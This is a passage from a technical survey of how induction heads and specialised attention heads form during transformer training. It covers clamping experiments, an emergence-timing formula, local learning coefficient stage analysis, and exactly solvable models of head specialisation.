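With smeared keys, one-layer models went through the change, which they otherwise never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier. Barez and colleagues point out that smeared keys alter how the mechanism forms, whereas removing a head from a finished model shows only what that model depends on. The one-layer result also counts against the idea that a general ability to combine layers is responsible, since a one-layer model has no layers to combine. Smeared keys may still help in other ways, because they give every head access to pairs of neighbouring tokens.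 The safest reading is that the change does not happen until some head can use the previous token.

In small models without feed-forward blocks, disabling induction heads removed almost all of the benefit from extra text in the context. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their large models, and they call the evidence for those models correlational.

### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

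Language models learn too many things at once for anyone to isolate the parts of this change, so Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a smaller problem. They trained a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks on sequences of five items: a handwritten character, its label, another character, its label, and then one of the two characters again. The model had to give that last character's label. The labels were random in every sequence, so memorising them did not help.

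At first the model learned only to split its probability between the two labels it had seen. Its loss stayed at $\ln2\approx0.69$ for a long time, then dropped almost to zero, and accuracy reached 99.99 percent. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour by the end. The model was right about 98 percent of the time using only Head 3, the strongest, and did about as well using the other seven together. The heads' contributions added up, and most of the heads were redundant.

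Singh and colleagues also trained the network with only one second-layer head switched on, repeating this for each of the eight heads. Every head learned the task, somewhat later than the full network did, and the loss still had a plateau and a sudden drop. So the explanation that Barez and colleagues give, that many gradual changes add up to a sharp one, can't be the main reason for the drop.

The explanation has to lie inside the circuit. To look there, Singh and colleagues used a method called clamping, which fixes some of the network's internal signals at their ideal values from the first step of training and lets the rest learn. They applied it to the network with only Head 3 in the second layer:

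| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same shape |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
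| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Matching means comparing the query with the right keys, and copying means turning the attended label into an output. The table suggests that the circuit has three parts, each of which learns smoothly when the other two already work. The second row is surprising because supplying attention to the previous token alone made little difference, even though researchers usually track it as a sign that induction heads will form.

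A toy model explains how smooth parts can produce a sudden drop. Singh and colleagues multiply three vectors together, but three numbers are enough to see the effect. Let the loss be

$$L=\tfrac12(1-abc)^2 .$$

Under gradient flow, $a$ changes at the rate $bc\,(1-abc)$, so it hardly moves while $b$ and $c$ are small. The same is true of the other two. Each part gets a training signal only to the extent that the rest of the circuit can use it. Fixing $c=1$ turns this into the two-weight network, and fixing $b=c=1$ leaves simple exponential learning. If every free number starts at 0.01, the loss reaches three levels at these times:

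| Parts still to learn | Loss 0.475 | Loss 0.25 | Loss 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.02 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Three | 96.6 | 98.7 | 99.6 |

Going from two parts to three makes the plateau about 35 times as long but lengthens the drop only from 2.4 to 3.0 units of time.

Knowing the parts also helps explain what delays the drop in loss. When Singh and colleagues added more kinds of character, matching took longer to learn on its own, but copying did not. When they added more possible labels, copying took much longer and matching was unaffected. Both changes delayed the drop in the full network, so the loss curve alone would not have shown which part had slowed.

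The division into exactly three parts is tentative. Judging whether a curve is smoothly exponential is partly done by eye, and the curve for matching alone was only roughly exponential. The task also requires almost nothing except induction, whereas a language model can lower its loss in many other ways while it learns induction.

### Not one symmetry-breaking event

The bump in the loss probably comes from a saddle point, which arises because the parts of one circuit multiply each other, as the two weights do in the two-weight network. The clamping results don't fit the explanation that interchangeable heads suddenly come to differ. When Singh and colleagues supplied the previous-token step and left one head in the second layer, the network had no interchangeable heads left to separate, but the loss still had a plateau and a sharp drop.

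Small initial differences between heads affect which one becomes an induction head. Head 3 learned fastest when each head was trained alone, and it was also the first to emerge in the full network. But Head 1 emerged second in the full network even though it was among the slower heads when trained alone, so the presence of one induction head seems to affect which head follows.

All eight heads came to do the same work to some degree, so they did not specialise either. The spare heads sped up learning, as extra heads also did in the linear attention that Zhang and colleagues analysed. Heads do specialise in a language model, where only some become induction heads, but there they also have other tasks to perform.

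It is less clear whether the change in language models depends on the same three parts. Measures of the loss's geometry divide this period of training into further stages, and exact theories cover only simplified copying heads.

### A formula for when induction heads appear

If the change depends on a few parts becoming good enough, its timing might be predictable. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) looked for a formula to predict it using only settings known before training. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights on a billion tokens of English web text, varying the batch size $B$ (sequences per update) and the context size $C$ (tokens per sequence). They also used six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

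For each run, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three straight segments to the curve: a flat start, a rise and a levelling off. The join between the flat start and the rise is the emergence point. Across 35 models, the number of updates before that point was approximately

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23 percent, and doubling the context size cuts it by 35 percent. But each update then uses twice as much text, so the number of tokens, $UBC$, goes up in both cases. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues reported therefore reflects their training settings and isn't a constant of language models.

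The formula does not include model size. When Aoyama and colleagues added it, its exponent was −0.003, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125. Even at the ends of that interval, a model a hundred times larger would form induction heads only about 1.8 times earlier or later.

Take the Pythia models, with a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048 tokens. Then $1024^{0.37}\approx13.0$ and $2048^{0.62}\approx113$, so

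$$U\approx\frac{574{,}000}{13.0\times113}\approx390,$$

or about 0.8 billion tokens. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, put the arrival of induction heads in Pythia at around step 1,000. They looked at only eight checkpoints, and the formula gives the start of the rise, so the two figures are compatible. In Pythia 160M, both come before L8H9's attention jumped to the repeated name, between steps 2,000 and 3,000.

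The smaller models allow a finer comparison. Aoyama and colleagues report emergence points for six settings, averaged over three random seeds:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates from the formula | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

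The formula's predictions are in the right order and usually within about a third of the observed values. That is good for a formula with only three constants, although Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to runs with these same settings.

### Is the formula a forecast?

The main result, a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed values, is for tokens rather than updates. The number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by $B$ and $C$, and the prediction also grows with $B$ and $C$. Even if every model formed induction heads after exactly 1,000 updates, the number of tokens would be $1{,}000\,BC$, which would correlate strongly with any prediction that increases with both.

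A stricter test is to fit the formula to some runs and predict the number of updates in the others. Aoyama and colleagues did this five times, each time holding out a fifth of the models, and the formula explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variation. This test is still a little easy because all six Pythia models have the same batch and context size, so when one is held out, others with identical settings are probably among the runs used for fitting. For the same reason, the Pythia models provide a lot of evidence about model size but very little about the two exponents.

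The small models of Olsson and colleagues provide an external test of the formula. They used a context of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per update, or roughly 128 sequences per batch. The formula predicts the change after about 360 updates, or 0.4 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw it at 1 to 3 billion tokens, so the prediction is three to eight times too early.

One possible reason is that the context was four times as long as any used to fit the formula. Aoyama and colleagues warn that very long contexts may delay induction heads, because the right token is harder to find. Another possible reason is that the formula has no term for the learning rate, which took 1.5 billion tokens to reach its maximum in Olsson and colleagues' small models but only about 10 million in Aoyama and colleagues' models. So the formula is useful for forecasting runs that resemble those it was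 fitted to, but it should not be trusted far outside them. None of the tests that Aoyama and colleagues report involved publishing a prediction before the run and then checking it.

Being able to predict when induction heads will appear is not a reason to make them appear as early as possible. With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens and the total amount of text held constant, larger batches made the heads appear after fewer updates, but the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64 and rose at larger sizes.

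### How much the text has to repeat itself

The formula gives the time when induction heads form, if they form at all. They did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Short passages contain few repeated pairs of tokens, so an induction head has little to predict.

Aoyama and colleagues separated two aspects of this repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B and the second E by F, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the second F. The reliability is 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

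They then generated text from the word-to-word statistics of real web pages while controlling both numbers, and trained 60 models on the results. The heads formed only above a boundary, roughly

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

For induction heads to form, the reliability has to be about 0.20 if half the tokens are repeats, and about 0.37 if only a tenth are. Reliability matters more than frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 produced induction heads, but text with the numbers swapped did not, even though both contain the same number of repeated pairs.

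This boundary doesn't carry over directly to natural text. In 64-token passages from the web corpus that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07, far below the boundary, yet induction heads formed in models trained on such passages. One likely reason is that repetition in natural text is concentrated in some passages, whereas the generated text spread it evenly. A passage about the Dursleys repeats their name constantly, while many others repeat almost nothing, and the averages don't show this difference.

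Repetition has a different effect from batch and context size. When Aoyama and colleagues selected natural passages with more repeated pairs, the start of the rise hardly moved but the rise was steeper, so the data can affect how abrupt the same change looks.

### Function-vector heads and learning from examples

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. Whether they do depends on how in-context learning is defined. Their score measures how much a long passage helps with prediction in general, but most people use the term for few-shot learning, in which the model is given several solved examples in a prompt, such as words paired with their opposites, and has to continue the pattern with a new word.

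Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot learning depends mainly on another type of head, the function-vector head. This head writes a vector that represents the task, such as "give the opposite", instead of copying a particular token. To identify these heads, they shuffled the answers in ten-example prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. The head's function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer.

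They compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa, because some heads score fairly high on both measures. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. The in-context learning score showed the opposite pattern in all but the smallest models, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues' result therefore holds for the in-context learning score, which they measured, but that score is a poor guide to few-shot learning.

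The two types of head also develop differently in the Pythia models. Induction scores rose sharply around step 1,000 and then levelled off or declined slightly. Function-vector scores began to rise only around step 16,000 and kept growing slowly until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy started to improve when the induction heads appeared, long before function-vector scores rose, and then improved gradually.

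But the two routes partly overlap. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so not every head needs that stage. The heads that changed may also do both jobs, with their induction scores falling because their attention is divided. Suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form would help settle this, but Yin and Steinhardt did not try it.

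A head's function at the end of training isn't always the one it first acquired. A head can take part in the abrupt change around step 1,000 and then gradually take on a different function over more than 100,000 steps.

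## Measuring hidden stages by the geometry of the loss

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. Researchers have used its rises and falls to divide training into stages that are hard to see in the loss curve. Unlike prefix-matching scores and clamping, the LLC is useful even to someone who doesn't already know how a mechanism works.

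### Flat directions and shrinking volumes

A solution is degenerate if some changes to its weights leave the loss the same. In the two-weight network, for example, the weights can move along the curve of solutions $uv=1$. An attention head's weights can move in many more directions without changing the loss. One can rotate its queries and keys together, or double one coordinate of every query and halve the same coordinate of every key. For queries with 32 coordinates, such changes span 1,024 independent directions in weight space.

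To measure degeneracy, take a small ball around a solution $w^*$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the weights inside it whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the loss at $w^*$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\bigl(\ln\tfrac1\epsilon\bigr)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number that equals 1 in the examples below, so the logarithm drops out.

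With a single weight and the loss $L=w^2$, the condition $w^2\le\epsilon$ holds for any $w$ between $-\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$. The volume is the width of this interval, $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. For $L=w^4$, the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac14$.

| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Allowed width for $w^2$ | Allowed width for $w^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
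| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing to $\lambda$. If the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per weight, their contributions add, so $w_1^2+w_2^4+w_3^4$ has an LLC of 1. A quadratic bowl in $d$ dimensions has $\lambda=d/2$. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of weights that affect the loss, with those that affect it only weakly counted for less. The two-weight network has $\lambda=\tfrac12$ at $uv=1$, because only movement across the curve of solutions raises the loss.

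The LLC differs from curvature. The loss $100w^2$ is much steeper than $w^2$ but has the same LLC. The Hessian is zero both for $w^4$ at its minimum and for a weight that has no effect on the loss, but the LLC is $\tfrac14$ for the first and 0 for the second. The LLC is the $\lambda$ in the free-energy formula of Chen and colleagues, where it raises the free energy of the hexagon more than that of the pentagon.

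### Sampling around a checkpoint

Nobody can compute such a volume for millions of weights, so researchers estimate the LLC with a random walk that starts at a checkpoint. Each step of the walk moves slightly downhill on a batch of data, adds random noise, and includes a pull back towards the checkpoint. After enough steps, the walk visits weights $w$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-n\beta L(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right),$$

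where $n\beta$ sets how strongly it favours a low loss and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. The estimate is the average rise in loss during the walk, multiplied by $n\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb E[L(w)]-L(w^*)\bigr).$$

In a degenerate landscape the walk visits many places with a low loss, so the estimate is small. Without the pull, the average loss is $1/(2n\beta)$ for $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ for $w^4$, so the formula gives exactly $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14$ respectively.

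The pull spoils this a little. For a loss of $aw^2$ the estimate becomes

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\cdot\frac{a}{a+\gamma/(2n\beta)}.$$

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) uses $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$. With these values, a direction with $a=30$ contributes 0.45 and one with $a=0.3$ only 0.04, although the true value is 0.5 for both, so in practice the estimates depend on curvature. Weakening the pull would reduce this bias but might let the walk escape to a better solution nearby. If the steps are too large, the estimate diverges, and if they are too small, the walk ends before it has settled. Settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints.

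A deeper problem is that the LLC is defined at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. At the saddle point of the two-weight network, the same settings give an estimate of about −0.02, although a true LLC is always positive. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, got stable estimates throughout training with a strong enough pull, but consider it an open problem why the method works there. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that the values are accurate in transformers, but they have some confidence in the order, meaning that a head with a higher estimate has a higher LLC.

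Estimating the LLC can also take more computation than training the model. Hoogland and colleagues spent about 6 GPU hours training a small language model and about 200 estimating its LLC at all the checkpoints. For later runs, they used fewer random walks to reduce the computation.

### Five stages in a small language model

That model had two layers of eight attention heads, no feed-forward blocks and about 3.4 million weights. It trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. To divide the run into stages, Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve and placed a boundary wherever its slope reached zero or came close. They then looked for changes in the model that matched each stage:

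| Steps | LLC | Changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Rises | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Rises | Starts to use token positions; learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Induction heads form; distant text starts to help with prediction |
| 17,000–50,000 | Mostly level | No major change found |

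The loss curve doesn't clearly show these boundaries. It has the small bump that usually accompanies induction heads, but the LLC reveals two stages in the circuit's formation. The LLC falls during the first stage, while the loss hardly changes, and rises during the second.

The first boundary fits the model's behaviour well. Around step 900, the model's predictions came closest to the statistics of token pairs, within 0.3 of the lowest possible cross-entropy. Deleting the position information made no noticeable difference before that step and increased the loss afterwards. The learning rate was constant, so a learning-rate schedule can't have caused the change, though one might have in the Pythia runs.

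But the LLC changed differently in a one-layer model. That model also began to use positions and learn longer sequences at step 900, though its LLC had already started to fall at step 400, and step 900 was its second boundary instead of its first.

The fall in the LLC between steps 6,500 and 8,500 is less reliable too. Hoogland and colleagues found the first four stages in all five of their random seeds. Wang and colleagues trained three more models with the same set-up, and in some of those runs the LLC never had this fall. They all still developed at least one previous-token head and one induction head, so the fall isn't necessary for induction.

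Hoogland and colleagues also noticed an earlier sign of the circuit. Before step 6,500, the future induction heads were beginning to read from the parts of the internal vectors that the future previous-token heads write to. Neither the heads' attention patterns nor the model's output had changed measurably by then. However, seeing this sign requires knowing which heads to compare, and the researchers knew this only from the finished model.

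The timing is another test of Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads appear. For a batch of 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that the rise starts after about 1,400 updates. Here the prefix-matching scores rose only after step 8,500, at least six times as late. The model is much smaller than those used to fit the formula and has no feed-forward blocks, which may explain the difference.

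### When the model gets simpler

Hoogland and colleagues found longer periods of falling LLC in a second model, with about 52,000 weights, that learned linear regression from examples. Each sequence came from a hidden rule that turns four numbers into one, with some noise. The model received up to eight inputs and predicted the output for each, using the earlier input-output pairs as evidence about the rule.

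For the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to answer zero, the best guess that ignores the examples. From step 1,000 to 40,000, it learned to use them. The ends of both stages are easy to see in the loss. From step 40,000 to 320,000, the LLC fell in two more stages, but the loss curve does not clearly show where either one ended. Predictions kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on unusually large inputs, as the model became more specialised to its training data.

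Many of the multipliers in the final normalisation layer shrank to zero, so the output depended on only a few coordinates of the internal vectors. If a multiplier is zero, the weights in the last layer that write to the corresponding coordinate have little effect on the output, so they can vary more freely. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC. They used no weight decay, so the training objective did not explicitly push these multipliers towards zero.

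The learning-rate schedule is a possible confounder in this experiment. The rate rose until step 250,000 and then declined, so it peaked midway through the second falling stage. The five seeds had very similar stages, but they all used the same schedule, so their similarity does not rule out the schedule as a cause.

The Hessian's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) and its largest eigenvalues revealed only one of the four boundaries. Between about steps 20,000 and 40,000, the curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, and after step 120,000 the curvature rose while the LLC fell.

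The falling stages are hard to fit into existing theories. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, a network uses more of its units after each escape, so it should become more complex. At every amount of data, the free-energy formula favours the simpler of two solutions with the same loss, so an ideal Bayesian learner would have no reason to pass through the more complex one first. Gradient descent evidently can take that route, and Hoogland and colleagues leave a full explanation open. Despite the word "drives" in their title, they say establishing a causal link between degeneracy and structure was beyond the scope of their work.

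### One curve for each head

An LLC for the whole network can't reveal which heads are changing. Wang and colleagues therefore refined it by letting the random walk change only one head's weights and by measuring the loss on kinds of text other than the training mixture. They applied this to all 16 heads in the same language-model run.

The curves for different heads started out similar and then diverged. A clustering algorithm grouped them by shape and height, using each head's LLC on ordinary text and on computer code. The groups largely matched the functions the heads had at the end:

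| Type of head | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to the previous token | 2 | – |
| Attends to the current token | 1 | – |
| Induction | – | 2 |
| Multigram | 5 | 6 |

A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as "prevent … from". Multigram heads are partly a catch-all type, because Wang and colleagues put every head that didn't fit another type into this one.

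They had evidence of what the heads do that didn't depend on the LLC or on attention patterns alone. They replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and found the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose the most. For one head in the second layer, 98 percent of these tokens were closing brackets, quotation marks and similar closing elements. For another head, the figure was 43 percent, which included words such as the "nor" that follows "neither". This shows what the heads contribute to prediction, although removing one head at a time can miss a function that several heads share.

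The match between clusters and types is convincing in the second layer. All the clustering methods separated the two induction heads from the other six, and a random choice of two heads would have only a 1 in 28 chance of picking that pair. The match is less clear in the first layer. With two clusters, one of the multigram heads was grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads, and which head split off next depended on the algorithm. Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by looking at the plots (three or four for the first layer, two or four for the second), because the usual statistical scores work poorly with only eight curves per layer. Clusters fitted to this run also sorted most heads correctly in three other runs, with a few mistakes in the first layer.

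The two induction heads had nearly identical final LLCs on ordinary text, but on code one head's LLC was clearly higher. Wang and colleagues inferred that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. A separate test, removing each head in turn, supported this: as they had expected, this head mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

The same curves showed that the two induction heads formed several thousand steps apart. To check this, Wang and colleagues removed each head in turn and measured how much the model still benefited from earlier text, using the in-context learning score. The score dropped at different times depending on which head remained, close to the peak in that head's LLC curve on code. With both heads present, the score had combined these two changes into one, even though it was designed to measure in-context learning.

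Some heads also changed function during training. At step 8,500, one first-layer head helped complete words such as "transient" and "transactions". By the end of training, it supported the bracket-matching head in the second layer. Wang and colleagues suspected this change after measuring the LLC on the predictions of a one-layer model, which represent the simple patterns a single layer can learn. On these predictions, the LLC of the first-layer multigram heads fell much further than that of the second-layer multigram heads. They then blocked only the signals from the first-layer multigram heads to the bracket-matching head. Late in training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on unnested ones.

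Methods that need less computation recover some of the same information. Wang and colleagues also measured how much the loss rose when they replaced each head's output with its output on a different text. At the end of training, this measure ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the LLC did. It showed more clearly than the LLC that one first-layer head was unusual early in training, when that head attended mostly to spaces. The LLC was better at distinguishing one of the induction heads and the current-token head. The LLC is probably most useful for choosing which heads and periods to examine with other methods.

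### Two heads that divide the numbers between them

The link between a falling LLC and specialisation is easier to see in a model that sorts numbers. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and no feed-forward block. It received ten different numbers between 0 and 50 and had to write them in order. At each step, a head should attend most to the smallest number larger than the current one and copy it to the output.

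The model learned to sort within the first hundred or so steps, while its LLC rose quickly. For a while afterwards, the heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers, and both the loss and the LLC stayed fairly constant. Then the heads divided the numbers into separate blocks, with one head copying each number. Both the LLC and the loss on the training distribution fell during this change.

Dividing the numbers between the heads helps them tell neighbours apart. Suppose the current number is 10 and the list also contains 12 and 15, so the head has to attend to 12 more than to 15. If its attention score falls steadily as numbers get larger, the two scores differ by the slope times 3, the gap between the numbers. A head that covers a narrow block can use a steeper slope without very large weights. When numbers in the training lists are closer together, the slopes should therefore be steeper and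 the blocks narrower. Urdshals and Urdshals found both, and the slope (relative to the size of the weights) multiplied by the average gap stayed close to 0.47 when they varied the gap about tenfold.

This specialisation differs from escaping a symmetric saddle. Two identical heads are equivalent to one, so separating them should make the network more complex. The heads in the sorting model had already learned different but overlapping jobs, and the network became simpler when they dropped the overlap. Once a head no longer copies a number, the exact attention it gives that number probably matters less, so some of its weights would be freer to vary.

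Specialisation can't be the only cause of the fall in the LLC, because the LLC also fell slightly in a model with one head, where there is no second head to divide the numbers with. Weight decay isn't the main cause, because without it the LLC still fell and the heads still divided the numbers, though less cleanly.

The training data determined the kind of specialisation. When Urdshals and Urdshals reduced the average gap between neighbouring numbers in the training lists from 4.7 to 2.2, the heads first divided the numbers as before. Then one head's blocks shrank until it switched to lowering the score of every number it attended to, much as L8H9 does with repeated names. The other head then copied all the numbers. The LLC fell further than in the original model. Removing the suppressing head did not affect accuracy, but it raised the loss slightly and made the model less confident. In GPT-2,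 by contrast, similar heads are thought to reduce overconfidence.

The variation in the gaps mattered as well as the average. Among datasets with a similar average gap, those with the least variation produced models in which one head was almost switched off. With more variation, the second head became a suppressor, and with still more, the two heads split the numbers between them.

The change from dividing to suppressing seems to go only one way. Further training on closely spaced lists turned the original model's divided heads into a copier and a suppressor, but further training on the original lists didn't turn them back. Two models with the same architecture can therefore finish training on the same data with different kinds of specialisation, depending on the data they were trained on before.

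### Finding the events after the boundaries

Urdshals and Urdshals chose their stage boundaries partly by eye, from the circuits and several curves. They point out that the rule used by Hoogland and colleagues would have missed the period when the heads overlapped. Missing that period would be a problem because the overlap makes the later division of labour visible.

To use the automatic rule, Hoogland and colleagues still had to choose how much to smooth the curve, how far apart to space the checkpoints and how close to zero a slope has to be. A clear peak or trough appears under most of these choices. The boundary at step 900 is less secure. The LLC was rising on both sides of it, so whether it counts depends on how close to zero the slope has to be. In three of the five seeds, the rule also subdivided the language model's last stage, but the estimates are so noisy by then that Hoogland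 and colleagues draw no conclusions from this.

Some matches between boundaries and events could be coincidences. On a logarithmic axis from step 100 to step 50,000, about a quarter of the length lies within 20 percent of one of the four boundaries. If twelve unrelated quantities each changed once at a random point on that axis, about three of the changes would land that close to a boundary. The better matches in these studies are closer than 20 percent and make sense together, but neither Hoogland and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how often their measures changed away from any boundary.

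In each case, the researchers also had the complete LLC curve before they explained its stages, and they already knew about induction heads from earlier research. Barez and colleagues extend their objection about retrospective evidence to the LLC, and add that nobody has yet demonstrated that a transition can be predicted before it happens. The prediction about the induction head and code doesn't meet this standard, because it was about a head's function in a finished model.

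Someone who estimated the LLC during training would still recognise a boundary late, because a peak can be identified only after the curve has turned down, and smoothing adds to the delay. A fall in the LLC might still give warning of what comes next, as it did before the induction heads formed in the main language-model run. But some of the other runs formed induction heads without that fall, and the one-layer model, which can't form ordinary induction heads, had a similar fall before a bump in its loss. To test such warnings fairly, researchers would need to fix the sampling settings and the boundary rule in advance, publish a forecast from the first part of a run, and count false alarms as well as correct forecasts.

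## Exactly solvable models of head specialisation

Nobody knows in advance which features of the text a language model's heads could learn, how strong those features are, or how much data each one requires. Theorists can set all of this by inventing a task simple enough to solve with equations. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová invented such a task and used it to work out how several heads change during training. Catteau and colleagues then used the same task to calculate how much data the heads need before they specialise.

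### Finding one token among noise

Each example is a sequence of $L$ tokens, and each token is a vector with $D$ coordinates. All the tokens are random noise, but one of them, at a random position $\epsilon$, also contains a signal. The model has to return that token. The signal is a combination of a few directions $k^*_f$ that stay the same in every sequence:

$$X_\epsilon=\text{noise}+\sum_f\theta_f\,k^*_f .$$

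The weights $\theta_f$ can change from one sequence to the next. The strength of a feature, $\nu_f$, is the average of $\theta_f^2$.

Each head consists of a single vector $k_h$. It scores each token $X_\ell$ by the dot product $k_h\cdot X_\ell$, turns the scores into attention weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted average of the tokens. The model averages the outputs of its $H$ heads. These heads are simpler than the ones in a language model because the query is the same for every sequence and the values are the tokens themselves, so a head learns only how to weight the tokens.

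Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so for large $D$ the squared error depends only on the attention weights:

$$\mathcal E=\mathbb E\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bigl(\delta_{\ell\epsilon}-\bar A_\ell\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $\bar A_\ell$ is the attention on token $\ell$, averaged over the heads, and $\delta_{\ell\epsilon}$ is 1 for the signal token and 0 for the others. When attention is spread evenly over ten tokens, the error is 0.9.

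The "flipping spike" case best shows why heads should differ. It has two features: the first always has weight $\sqrt{\nu_1}$, while the second has weight $+\sqrt{\nu_2}$ in half the sequences and $-\sqrt{\nu_2}$ in the rest. A head aligned with the positive version of the second feature will put little attention on the signal token whenever the sign is negative.

Suppose there are ten tokens and two heads. Ignoring noise in the scores, the constant feature gives the signal token a score of 2 in both heads, and every other token scores 0. If a head also responds to the flipping feature, the signal token scores 4 when the feature's sign matches that head and 0 when it doesn't.

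| Response to the flipping feature | Attention on the signal token, positive sign | Attention on the signal token, negative sign | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither head responds | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Both heads look for the positive sign | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| One head looks for each sign | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Two identical heads do worse by following the flipping feature than by ignoring it, but two opposed heads do better by following it because one of them always has the right sign.

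### A fast common phase and a slower split

Each head has $D$ weights, but Sagitova and colleagues proved that a few order parameters are enough to describe training when $D$ is very large. The most important are the overlaps $m_{hf}=k_h\cdot k^*_f$ between each head and each feature. The others describe how the heads overlap with one another outside the feature directions. Under online learning, where every batch is new, the order parameters follow gradient flow if the learning rate divided by the batch size shrinks faster than $1/D$.

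For the flipping spike, training has two phases. A head with random weights overlaps with either feature by only about $1/\sqrt D$. Even from zero overlap, moving towards the constant feature lowers the error, so all the heads immediately start moving that way. A small step towards the flipping feature doesn't lower the error, because it helps with one sign as much as it hurts with the other. After the heads have moved towards the constant feature, they are near a saddle point, and the tiny difference between them has to grow exponentially, as in the committee machines of the 1990s.

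Sagitova and colleagues simulated two heads in $D=10{,}000$ dimensions, with ten tokens and both features at strength 2. They measured time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The heads began to learn the constant feature at around time 1 and split along the flipping feature at around time 10. The second time grows as $\ln D$, so the gap between the two phases widens slowly as $D$ increases. Raising $D$ from 10,000 to a million would make the time to the split only about one and a half times as long.

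Not all of these results are equally secure:

| Result | Status |
|---|---|
| A few order parameters determine the error and the course of training | Proved for $D\to\infty$ and small learning rates |
| The heads learn the constant feature together, in a time that doesn't grow with $D$ | Proved |
| The heads split after a time of order $\ln D$ | Stated as proved for a weak constant feature and small initial weights; simulations with larger values agree |
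| The split becomes a sharp transition as $D\to\infty$ | Conjecture, with a heuristic argument and simulations |
| The heads learn strong features before weak ones | Calculated for the start of the split; heuristic and simulated afterwards |

The proof of the $\ln D$ result has a gap. Its detailed argument covers the noisy escape only when there is no constant feature. In the flipping spike, the heads have already learned a constant feature, and Sagitova and colleagues say only that they believe similar reasoning works in that case.

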